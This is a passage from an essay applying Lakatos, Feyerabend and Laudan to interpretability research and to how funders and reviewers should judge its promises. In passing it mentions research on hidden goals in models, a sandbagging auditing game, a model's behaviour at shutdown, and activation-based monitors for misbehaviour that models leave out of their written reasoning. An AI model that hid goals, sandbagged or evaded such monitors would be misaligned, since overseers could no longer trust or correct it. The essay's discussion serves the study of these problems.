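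This history affects how much credit the field deserves. Neuroscientists were using sparse coding, the forerunner of sparse autoencoders, by 1996, and had been reporting neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998. Interpretability researchers adapted both the observation and the method. They deserve credit for the predictions they confirmed with these ideas, but the ideas themselves are weak evidence that the programme is inventive. Sharkey considers it unfortunate that the field inherited them, because neuroscientists have not made much progress with them.

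Sharkey suggests that parameter decomposition, which his own team develops, might start a third wave. It treats the components of a network's parameters as its mechanisms, and defines a feature as a property of the input that activates one of those mechanisms. Second-wave researchers never agreed on a definition of a feature, and this would supply one. It might also prevent features from splitting indefinitely. He stresses that parameter decomposition solves these problems only "in theory" so far.

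A Kuhnian crisis depends partly on how researchers feel, and discontented researchers can be wrong about a programme's prospects. Lakatos would ask what the new approach predicts. A good candidate from Sharkey's essay is that if a component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove that component without changing the model's output on any text that doesn't use the fact. Confirming this prediction on a large model would be a much better reason to adopt the approach than its predecessor's failures.

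In 2026, Cammarata claimed that neurons were readable all along. If he is right, the problem that ended the first wave was partly that researchers misread neurons, and they may need to return to something like the first wave's methods.

### A retreat or a better problem?

Lakatos complained that each new problem took Carnap further from the one he had started with. Interpretability's original safety problem was to find out whether a model has dangerous tendencies. By 2024 many researchers were instead working on the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders, a problem that existed only because they had chosen to use autoencoders. Extracting a hidden goal or detecting a plan the model hasn't stated clearly returns to the original problem. Researchers can also visibly fail at these new tasks, which is the best argument that the two teams have found a better problem.

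Proxy tasks mostly reward finding something that is present in a model, but the harder part of the original problem was showing that something is absent. Olah hoped to establish that a model would never lie, and Hubinger's plan required researchers to show that no intention to deceive existed anywhere in a model. Google DeepMind's team answers "Maybe?" when asked whether it is giving up. It accepts that, in a strictly technical sense, it has abandoned complete reverse-engineering, but it thinks AI can go well without that. This may be true, but developers will still need evidence that faults are absent once they can no longer rely, as METR did, on the models' limited capabilities.

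The teams have also made success easier to claim. Google DeepMind's team used to limit itself to work that was both mechanistic and aimed at understanding, but now includes work that is either. Under the wider definition, the explanation of Gemini's behaviour at shutdown counts as a success, although it came from reading the model's text and rewriting a prompt. A team can reasonably ignore such labels when deciding what to do next, but they matter for judging the research programme, because if it counts rival methods as its own, it can no longer be shown to do worse than them.

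The change therefore seems to help researchers detect faults but move them away from ruling faults out. This may still be sensible, because a team that learns to find planted goals reliably might return to the harder problem with better tools, much as Newton began by treating a planet as a point before working on more realistic models.

| What to observe | Sign of a retreat | Sign of a better problem |
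|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that models leave out of their text | Monitors that read text still catch as much as those that read activations | Monitors that read activations catch more, and their lead grows as written reasoning becomes less informative |
| Methods behind successful proxy tasks | Mostly prompting and reading text | Often model internals, after simpler methods have failed |
| New generations of models | Each one needs a new set of tricks | Methods developed on one generation work on the next |
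| Ruling out hidden goals | Researchers stop working on it | Researchers return to it with lower and better-measured error rates |

The comparison of monitors could come soonest. Researchers could repeat AuditBench on two models from the same developer, one of which does much more of its reasoning without writing it down, and give both the same hidden behaviours. If Lindsey is right, tools that read activations should do better relative to text-only tools on the model that writes down less of its reasoning. If that has not happened by June 2028, when the longest of his team's new deadlines expires, Anthropic will have lost one of its main reasons for the change. If researchers can fully interpret GPT-1 by then, that would suggest both teams left the ambitious programme too early.

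## How funders and venues should weigh a promise

The teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic could decide for themselves to change direction. Foundations, government agencies, journals and conferences have to judge work that other people want to do, often before it has produced any results. A programme's record helps them, but a programme may recover from a poor record, or build a good one without ever making an AI system safer.

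### Lakatos's advice to editors and foundations

Lakatos mostly avoided telling scientists what to do about a degenerating programme, but he did advise journal editors and research funders. In a 1971 essay, reprinted in his *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, he wrote that scientists may stay with a degenerating programme if they are honest about the risk, but mostly only in private. He said editors should refuse their papers, which will usually either repeat the old position or explain away contrary evidence by changing the wording, and that "research foundations, too, should refuse money."

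His advice to refuse money fits badly with the rest of the passage, in which he accuses Feyerabend and Kuhn of confusing the appraisal of a programme with advice about what to do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he wanted philosophers to appraise programmes, not to advise scientists or grant-giving agencies. The advice also removes much of the freedom he had just granted, because few people can study large neural networks in private without a salary or computing power.

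Feyerabend's argument applies to foundations as much as to scientists. He concluded in *Against Method* that if Lakatos's standards permit every choice, they only provide words for describing what scientists have done (quoted in the blog post *Feyerabend 16*, 2018). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops his comparison with anarchism by imagining a state whose police may call people criminals but may never arrest anyone. Lakatos gave his standards the equivalent of a power of arrest when he told foundations to refuse money, and refusing money can end programmes that would have recovered.

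Lakatos's own account of nuclear physics contains a likely example. In 1933–4 Enrico Fermi published a theory of beta decay, a kind of radioactivity in which a nucleus emits an electron. Measurements sharply contradicted it, especially those on a substance called radium E, and Lakatos found no serious sign of progress by 1936. The physicists Wu and Moszkowski, whom he quotes, later explained that the test was unfair because radium E, for years the only suitable source for measuring the distribution of electron energies, turned out to be a very special case. The theory is now known to predict such distributions very accurately. Lakatos thought the verdict on Fermi's wider programme was still not quite clear, but a foundation that followed his advice in 1936 would have had good grounds to refuse to fund it.

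Feyerabend also doubted that history could support such a rule. *The methodology of scientific research programmes* (2012), the online edition of an essay he published in 1981, discusses historical studies by Lakatos's followers. They found that programmes which replaced their rivals usually stood in a different relation to the evidence from the programmes they defeated. If they were right, Feyerabend wrote, they had discovered an interesting sociological law, but they presented it as a standard of rationality. A foundation could still use such a law. If programmes that predict new facts usually win, it has a reason to fund them, though not to put all its money into them.

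Lakatos acknowledged in a footnote that people would disagree about which papers and grants to refuse. He compared his standards to a judge directing a jury. The judge tells the jurors to look for signs of progress or degeneration, but they have to use common sense in each case, and their verdict must be open to appeal. This comparison is more useful than the advice to refuse papers and grants. A foundation that turns down a project could publish its reasons and state which result would change its mind, so that applicants know what evidence an appeal would need.

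### Accepting a claim and working on it

The philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished between accepting a theory and pursuing it. As Fischer explains in *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments*, scientists who accept a theory choose it over its competitors and treat it "as if it were true". Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, describe pursuit as making an idea precise, applying it to new cases, drawing out its consequences and testing them. Scientists can do this without believing the idea or even thinking it probable.

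A foundation needs this distinction because it cannot judge new work by results. The essay *What Should We Do in Science?* points out that a new research programme can't have had much success before anyone has developed it. If funders required success first, they could not support new programmes.

A company that cites interpretability to argue that a model is safe to release is asking people to accept a claim. METR was right to judge Anthropic's risk report strictly, because a mistake could have harmed people who had no part in the decision. A researcher who asks for a year's salary to try a new way of decomposing a network can reasonably offer much weaker evidence, because they are only asking for a chance to pursue an idea.

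People in other fields also confuse whether a theory is justified with whether it is worth pursuing. The philosopher Cabrera thinks both sides of the debate over string theory, a proposed account of fundamental physics, make this mistake. The theory has little direct experimental support. Some critics accuse its supporters of betraying the scientific method, while some defenders want to widen the method to include their arguments. Cabrera thinks the defenders' arguments are better as reasons to keep working on the theory than as justification for it.

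People arguing about interpretability can similarly confuse whether a tool works now with whether it is worth developing. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer from a poor record of practical returns that people should assume the mechanistic approach will fail. But a poor record is a much better reason to reject claims about what the tools can do now than to stop all work on them. Supporters make the opposite mistake if they treat an exciting prospect as evidence that a tool works. The two questions are still connected, because each failed prediction should lower our estimate of later success. Duerr and Fischer agree that early results can rightly encourage further work, and they cite confirmed novel predictions as one sign that more successes may follow.

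### What makes an idea worth pursuing

Laudan proposed judging whether a theory is worth pursuing by how fast it has recently been solving problems. Duerr and Fischer object that this rate depends partly on how many people work on the theory. General relativity developed quickly after 1915, stagnated from about 1925 to 1955 while most physicists worked on other things, and then recovered dramatically. By Laudan's standard, it would not have been worth pursuing during those thirty years. Interpretability may now have the opposite problem, because it produces many papers but also employs many researchers. A funder would have to look at progress per researcher to judge the ideas themselves.

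Duerr and Fischer prefer to weigh the expected gain from an idea against the resources needed to investigate it. They take this approach from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who observed that hypotheses are plentiful and that testing them takes a lot of resources. To judge the gain, they consider whether the idea is likely to be accurate, explain a lot, connect facts that seemed unrelated, fit with other knowledge and lead to new research. Simple and familiar ideas take fewer resources to investigate. Duerr and Fischer do not expect anyone to reduce the resulting considered judgement to a single number.

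Superposition did very well on these criteria in 2022. It was simple, it explained a puzzling observation, and it suggested a new method. If Cammarata is right that networks do not store features this way in their neurons, the hypothesis was false about neurons but still worth pursuing. If anything went wrong, it was that many people worked on its consequences before anyone had thoroughly checked the original examples.

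Duerr and Fischer also require evaluators to be consistent, meaning that their ranking of the criteria should match the judgements they make about other cases. If a foundation excuses a circuit-tracing project's lack of a baseline because the work is young, it should excuse the same lack in an equally young project on representation engineering. Evaluators should also be competent and impartial. Many of the most competent people in interpretability work for companies with an interest in the answer, so a foundation may need to include statisticians or neuroscientists who have no favourite method.

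This account is of limited use for safety decisions because it covers only benefits to knowledge, and Duerr and Fischer acknowledge that real decision-makers have other goals. A beautiful theory of how networks represent the days of the week could meet all their criteria, but a safety funder would still have to ask what someone could do with it.

The *no-lose theorem*, an argument that an experiment will teach something important whatever its result, is especially useful to funders. Physicists made this argument for the Large Hadron Collider, which would either find the Higgs boson or rule it out. Google DeepMind's comparison of sparse autoencoders with linear probes on harmful requests had the same property on a small scale. If the autoencoders had done better on unfamiliar requests, people would have had a reason to use them, and when they did worse, the team had a reason to work on something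 else. A project that trains a larger dictionary and looks for interesting items has no comparable way to produce an informative negative result.

Fischer extends the idea of pursuit from theories to experiments and facilities, such as future particle colliders. The nearest equivalent in interpretability is a shared set of models with known hidden faults, like the 56 in AuditBench. Researchers who favour different tools can all use such a set, so a funder can pay for it without having to guess which tool will work best.

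### How promises raise money

Sociologists of expectations study what promises do before anyone knows whether they will come true (Borup, Brown and colleagues, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, 2006). Brown and Michael, in *A Sociology of Expectations* (2003), write that expectations matter most before a technology reaches the market, when nobody has yet shown that it is useful but investment has to continue. Much of interpretability's safety work is in this position.

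Joly and Le Renard (2021), drawing on a 1993 study by the sociologist Harro van Lente, describe how a promise makes a new technology seem necessary or at least highly desirable, coordinates many people's expectations so that they can plan around the same future, and helps set the technology on a particular path. Amodei's promise of an "MRI for AI" could have all of these effects. Students can train for it, investors can look for companies that might build it, and people in government can assume that something like it will exist.

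A promise can be useful even if it is too optimistic. If everyone waited for proof that interpretability would make models safer, nobody would build the tools that could supply the proof. But funding also creates pressure to keep making promises. A grant pays for staff, students and computers, and the team needs another grant to keep them. Many application forms ask for the expected benefits to society. An applicant who says the work is worth trying but will probably produce none will usually lose to one who describes a lie detector for advanced AI.

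This can produce exaggeration even when everyone is honest. Suppose ten teams each have an idea with a 5% chance of success, and each makes an honest but imprecise estimate of that chance. Some will say 2% and others 12%. A foundation that funds the team with the highest estimate will nearly always fund one that overestimated. The funded team then has to explain its disappointing results, while the teams that estimated more cautiously may have left the field.

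This mechanism is a reason to discount promises a little and to check what became of earlier ones, but it does not show that interpretability researchers have exaggerated. Olah described his most ambitious goals as dreams, and Google DeepMind's team published its disappointments at some length. A funder could ask every applicant to list the main forecasts in their previous applications, with the outcomes. Anthropic's public archive of its former safety goals is a reasonable model, even though its entry on interpretability was vague. Applicants who promised little and delivered it would then gain some advantage. Reviewers would also see which promises had no dates and so could not be marked right or wrong.

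### Who pays for interpretability

The field's money comes from foundations concerned about catastrophic risks, governments, companies that build large models, and venture investors. These funders create different pressures because they give money on different terms.

Several of the leading teams work at companies, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These teams don't have to apply for grants, but they must stay useful to their employers, which also control what they can publish. The 18-month limit that Anthropic's team has set itself makes sense for a company that has to decide whether to release its next model, but it leaves slower work to others. Companies also pay for some outside research, such as Shone and Dunlap's work on neurons.

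Governments mainly want to know whether the methods work. The UK AI Security Institute, for example, hosted the sandbagging game, which produced a poor result. A government that sells no models has less to lose from such a result than a company does. It can also have its own staff play both sides, so the investigators don't have to rely on a developer to design the test.

Venture investors expect to profit, either because the company finds customers or because someone buys it. Goodfire's researchers claim that neurons are readable. This is a scientific hypothesis, but it could also raise the price that a buyer such as OpenAI would pay for the company. That doesn't make the claim false, but it does mean that someone without a stake in Goodfire should pay for the independent tests, which cost little compared with the sums under discussion.

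Foundations are the freest of these funders, since they have no product to sell and can wait longer for results. But they have to take advice from people in the field, who may recommend more of what they already do. Foundations could use their freedom to fund work that the others have little reason to support, such as replications, comparisons between rival companies' methods and attempts to rule out hidden goals in models.

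### Paying for a test first

A funder does not have to choose between refusing a risky project and paying for all of it. Suppose a project costs 10 and has a 5% chance of producing a benefit worth 100 in the same units. On average it returns 0.05 × 100 = 5, so a foundation that pays the full cost loses 5. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Now suppose the foundation first spends 1 of the 10 on a test and pays the other 9 only if the project passes. Of the projects that would eventually succeed, 80% pass the test, but so do 20% of those that would fail.

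1. The chance that the project is good and passes is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04.
2. The chance that it is bad and passes is 0.95 × 0.20 = 0.19.
3. The foundation therefore pays for the second stage 23% of the time, and its average cost is 1 + 9 × 0.23 = 3.07.
4. The average benefit is 0.04 × 100 = 4.
5. The average gain is 4 − 3.07 = 0.93.

The foundation gains because 76% of the time (0.95 × 0.80) it discovers a bad project early and keeps the 9. The test doesn't make the project any better, and the foundation loses the one in five good projects that fail it.

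How much the foundation gains depends on how well the test separates good projects from bad ones.

| Good projects that pass | Bad projects that pass | Chance of success after a pass | Average gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 46% | +2.2 |
| 80% | 20% | 17% | +0.9 |
| 80% | 31% | 12% | About 0 |
| 80% | 50% | 8% | −1.6 |
| 80% | 80% | 5% | −4.2 |
| 50% | 20% | 12% | −0.4 |

When half or more of the bad projects pass, the expected benefit of a project that passes is less than 9, so the foundation should not pay the other 9, and running the test wastes money. The last row resembles the case of radium E, where a good theory could easily fail the only available test.

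Null controls therefore matter as much to funders as to scientists, because they help measure how often a bad project passes. A foundation that judged projects by readability scores would be near the fifth row of the table, because random networks often score about as well as trained ones. A foundation that tested whether a new tool helps investigators find a planted fault they would otherwise miss should be closer to the second row, although nobody has measured this.

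Once applicants know the test, some will work on passing it instead of on the project, and the share of bad projects that pass will rise. In this example, a rise from 20% to 31% would be enough to cancel the whole gain. A foundation can slow this down by having outsiders run the test with material the applicants have not seen, as in an auditing game.

A second test can help more. Suppose the foundation spends 1 on the first test, 1 on a second test if the project passes the first, and the remaining 8 only if it passes both. If the second test has the same pass rates and its errors are independent of the first, the average gain rises to 1.4, but the foundation keeps only 64% of the good projects. If both tests share a flaw, such as giving a method credit for detecting words in the text, a bad project that passes one will probably pass the other, and the second test will add very little.

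With the original pass rates, the foundation gains on average from testing first if the project's chance of success is above about 4%, compared with 10% if it pays for everything at once. Above about 28%, it does better to skip the test and pay the full cost, because a test that rejects a fifth of the good projects then does more harm than good. These figures leave out the drawbacks of short grants. A researcher with money for six months cannot easily hire anyone, and may choose a problem that is sure to give a presentable result in that time.

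The most serious difficulty in weighing a promise is that nobody can tell a 3% chance of success from a 6% chance. In *Feyerabend's well-ordered science*, Shaw (2018) argues that several well-known models for dividing research money wrongly assume we can predict what future research will find. He also notes that attempts to correct for reviewers' biases have raised the reliability of grant reviews only to 0.47, when the usual standard is between 0.8 and 0.9. He then considers allocating money by lottery.

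A lottery would suit the first stage better than the second, because first-stage grants are small and reviewers know least then. A foundation could reject proposals that are plainly unsound or don't name a test, then choose at random from the rest. This would also reduce the reward for exaggeration, because a bolder promise would not improve an applicant's chances in the draw. By the second stage there are results, and ignoring them would be wasteful.

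### Neglected work, short timelines and shared assumptions

The value of a grant depends on what others are already doing. Suppose again that each team has a 5% chance of solving some problem, that the chances are independent, and that a second solution adds nothing. The first team adds 5 percentage points to the chance that someone solves it. Ten teams together have a 40% chance, so an eleventh adds only 3 points. A foundation might therefore do better to support a slightly weaker idea that nobody else is pursuing.

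People disagree about which ideas are neglected, and the answer can change. If most new researchers take Google DeepMind's advice and avoid complete reverse-engineering, that work will become more neglected and an extra researcher will add more. But neglect alone is a poor reason to fund an idea. Researchers may have unfairly overlooked it, or everyone competent may have tried it and given up. A funder has to find out which happened, and the easiest way is to read published negative results.

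How soon very capable AI is expected to arrive affects the calculation in two ways. If a project needs eight years and its results have an even chance of coming too late to be used, its expected benefit falls by half. Testing first also delays the project. In the original example, the test yields an average gain of 0.93, but a delay that reduced the benefit by more than about 23% would cancel that gain. Funders who expect decisive developments within a few years should therefore prefer tests that take weeks, and should sometimes pay for both stages at once.

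Short timelines are usually a reason to favour methods that are nearly ready, such as probes. They can also make slower work on ruling out hidden goals more urgent, since METR is reassured mainly by the models' limited capabilities, and those limits will disappear sooner. A foundation that is unsure about timelines could fund some of both. The companies already have strong reasons to develop tools for immediate use, so the foundation's money probably makes more difference to the slower work.

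Spreading money over many projects helps less if the projects share an assumption. Suppose ten projects all depend on one hypothesis that has a 10% chance of being right, and each has a 50% chance of success if it is. Each project then has a 5% chance of success overall. But the chance that at least one succeeds is only about 10%, because all ten fail if the hypothesis is wrong. If the ten projects had independent 5% chances, the chance that at least one succeeds would be about 40%.

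Much of the work on sparse autoencoders after 2022 depended on superposition in this way. A foundation could have supported dozens of teams in several countries and still have relied almost entirely on one hypothesis. At little cost, it could also have paid a few people to look for evidence against that hypothesis, as Cammarata later did. Duerr and Fischer observe that rival theories can coexist more easily while people are only pursuing them, since nobody has to decide yet which one is true. A foundation can therefore support parameter decomposition, the study of single neurons and improved dictionaries at the same time without contradicting itself.

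The value of a clear failure can also help justify a grant. In the original example, the full project costs 10 and loses 5 on average. If a clear failure would save other teams work worth 6, the project instead gains 0.7 on average (5 + 0.95 × 6 − 10). Other teams save that work only if they hear about the failure, so the foundation should make publishing the result a condition of the grant.

### A record kept on company websites and forums

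Editors could not confine a degenerating interpretability programme to private discussion by refusing its papers, although Lakatos assumed they could. Anthropic publishes many of its main results on its own website, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, and reports its findings about released models in system cards. Some of the most important assessments of the field are essays and forum posts with readers' comments underneath, including Google DeepMind's post on its change of direction, Gao's reply and Casper's scored forecasts.

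Publishing this way gets results out quickly, lets authors include as many examples as they like, and spares them from having to persuade an editor that a failure is interesting. Readers sometimes improve the work, as Nanda did when he warned that one of Bushnaq's estimates was hard to make precise. When Anthropic invited comments on its J-space study, Nanda repeated the main experiments himself, which is more than conference reviewers normally do.

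But commenters choose what to read, and authors can ignore them. A company that invites experts chooses which ones. Nobody is responsible for asking the dull questions, such as whether the team tried a linear probe or how many dictionary items it examined before picking the ones it shows. A reader from outside the field may also struggle to tell a careful report from a striking demonstration, since both appear in the same polished format.

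Journals and conferences can no longer keep work from readers, but they can still certify it. Their certification is worth having only if it guarantees something that publication on a company's website does not. Funders have more influence, because they can make the same standards a condition of their grants, wherever the work appears. For research that companies fund themselves, the best substitute is probably an assessor like METR, with access to the internal evidence and the right to publish its conclusions.

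### What reviewers could require

**Baselines.** Reviewers could ask authors to compare a new method with the simplest one that could do the same job, and to tune both with equal effort. Kantamneni and colleagues' early results in favour of autoencoders disappeared when they did this. A new method usually loses to one that people have been improving for years, so reviewers should require authors to report the comparison but not to win it. A paper whose method loses could still deserve publication if it explains why the method might overtake the baseline and how much it would have to improve.

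Authors could run null controls, applying their method to an untrained network, shuffled labels or random directions, and report the results beside the real one. Some of these controls take almost no extra computing. Others take far more, since a team may have to train a new autoencoder for every random network. Reviewers could accept a few runs on a small model from a university group and expect more from a company. Some discoveries have no obvious control at first. For example, an untrained model can't write a couplet, so it is hard to say what its plan for a rhyme would look like.

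**Predictions stated in advance.** Before the main experiment, authors could deposit a dated note with a third party saying what they expect and how confident they are. This would show which findings are novel in Zahar's sense. The third party matters because a team that keeps its own notes could write ten predictions and publish the one that came true. Researchers doing exploratory work often have no prediction, and a strict rule would encourage them to invent one, so they could write that they have none. A wrong prediction can also make a paper stronger. Anthropic's study of Claude's rhymes would have been stronger with a dated record of what the researchers expected, which turned out to be wrong.

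Venues that publish only successes can make a useless method look effective. If twenty teams try such a method and each has a 5% chance of a lucky success, there is a 64% chance that at least one succeeds. Venues could instead decide whether to publish based on the question and the plan, before anyone has seen the results. This would take reviewers time and would work badly for quick exploratory projects, whose plans change every week. When a result is negative, reviewers also have to judge whether the method failed or the authors applied it badly. Authors can help by showing that the same code works on an easy case with a known answer.

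Applying all of these requirements to every paper would drive early work out of the journals and onto company websites. It makes more sense to let the requirements depend on what the authors claim.

| What the authors claim | What reviewers should require | What they can leave out |
|---|---|---|
| "We noticed something odd that may be worth studying" | A full account of how the authors found it and how much else they looked at | Baselines and advance predictions |
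| "The network computes its answer this way" | An intervention, null controls and a prediction about a new case | Proof that the finding is useful |
| "This tool helps people to find faults" | A strong baseline, cases unlike the ones used to develop the tool, and the rate of false alarms | An explanation of why the tool works |
| "This evidence supports releasing the model" | All of these, with review by outsiders who can see the withheld material | Nothing |

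Authors would then have a reason to claim no more than they can support. The scheme's weakness is that readers often remember a modest observation as a discovery, and press coverage can quickly present it as one. Reviewers can ask authors to state in the abstract what kind of claim they are making, so that journalists at least have a chance to report it correctly.

### Olah's case for qualitative evidence

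Olah would object to some of this emphasis on measurement. In *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues pointed out that the discovery of cells changed biology even though it was a qualitative result, made by looking through microscopes. The evidence for curve detectors was also largely qualitative. It consisted of seven separate arguments rather than a single decisive number, and an error in one argument would not have undermined the others.

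Measuring too early can also do harm. If reviewers demand a number, researchers will find one, and may then spend a long time improving it, as Google DeepMind's team did with reconstruction error. A detailed description of something strange would sometimes contribute more.

However, people easily see meaning in selected examples, as the case of the BERT neuron showed. Someone who doubted the microscopists' claim that cells existed could put a different piece of cork under the lens. Interpretability researchers can offer a similar check by releasing the model, the code and all the examples, not just the best ones. Companies usually refuse to do this for the largest commercial models.

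When a release is impossible, authors could at least show a random sample of the texts that activate a neuron beside the most striking ones. Even a new project could do this quickly.
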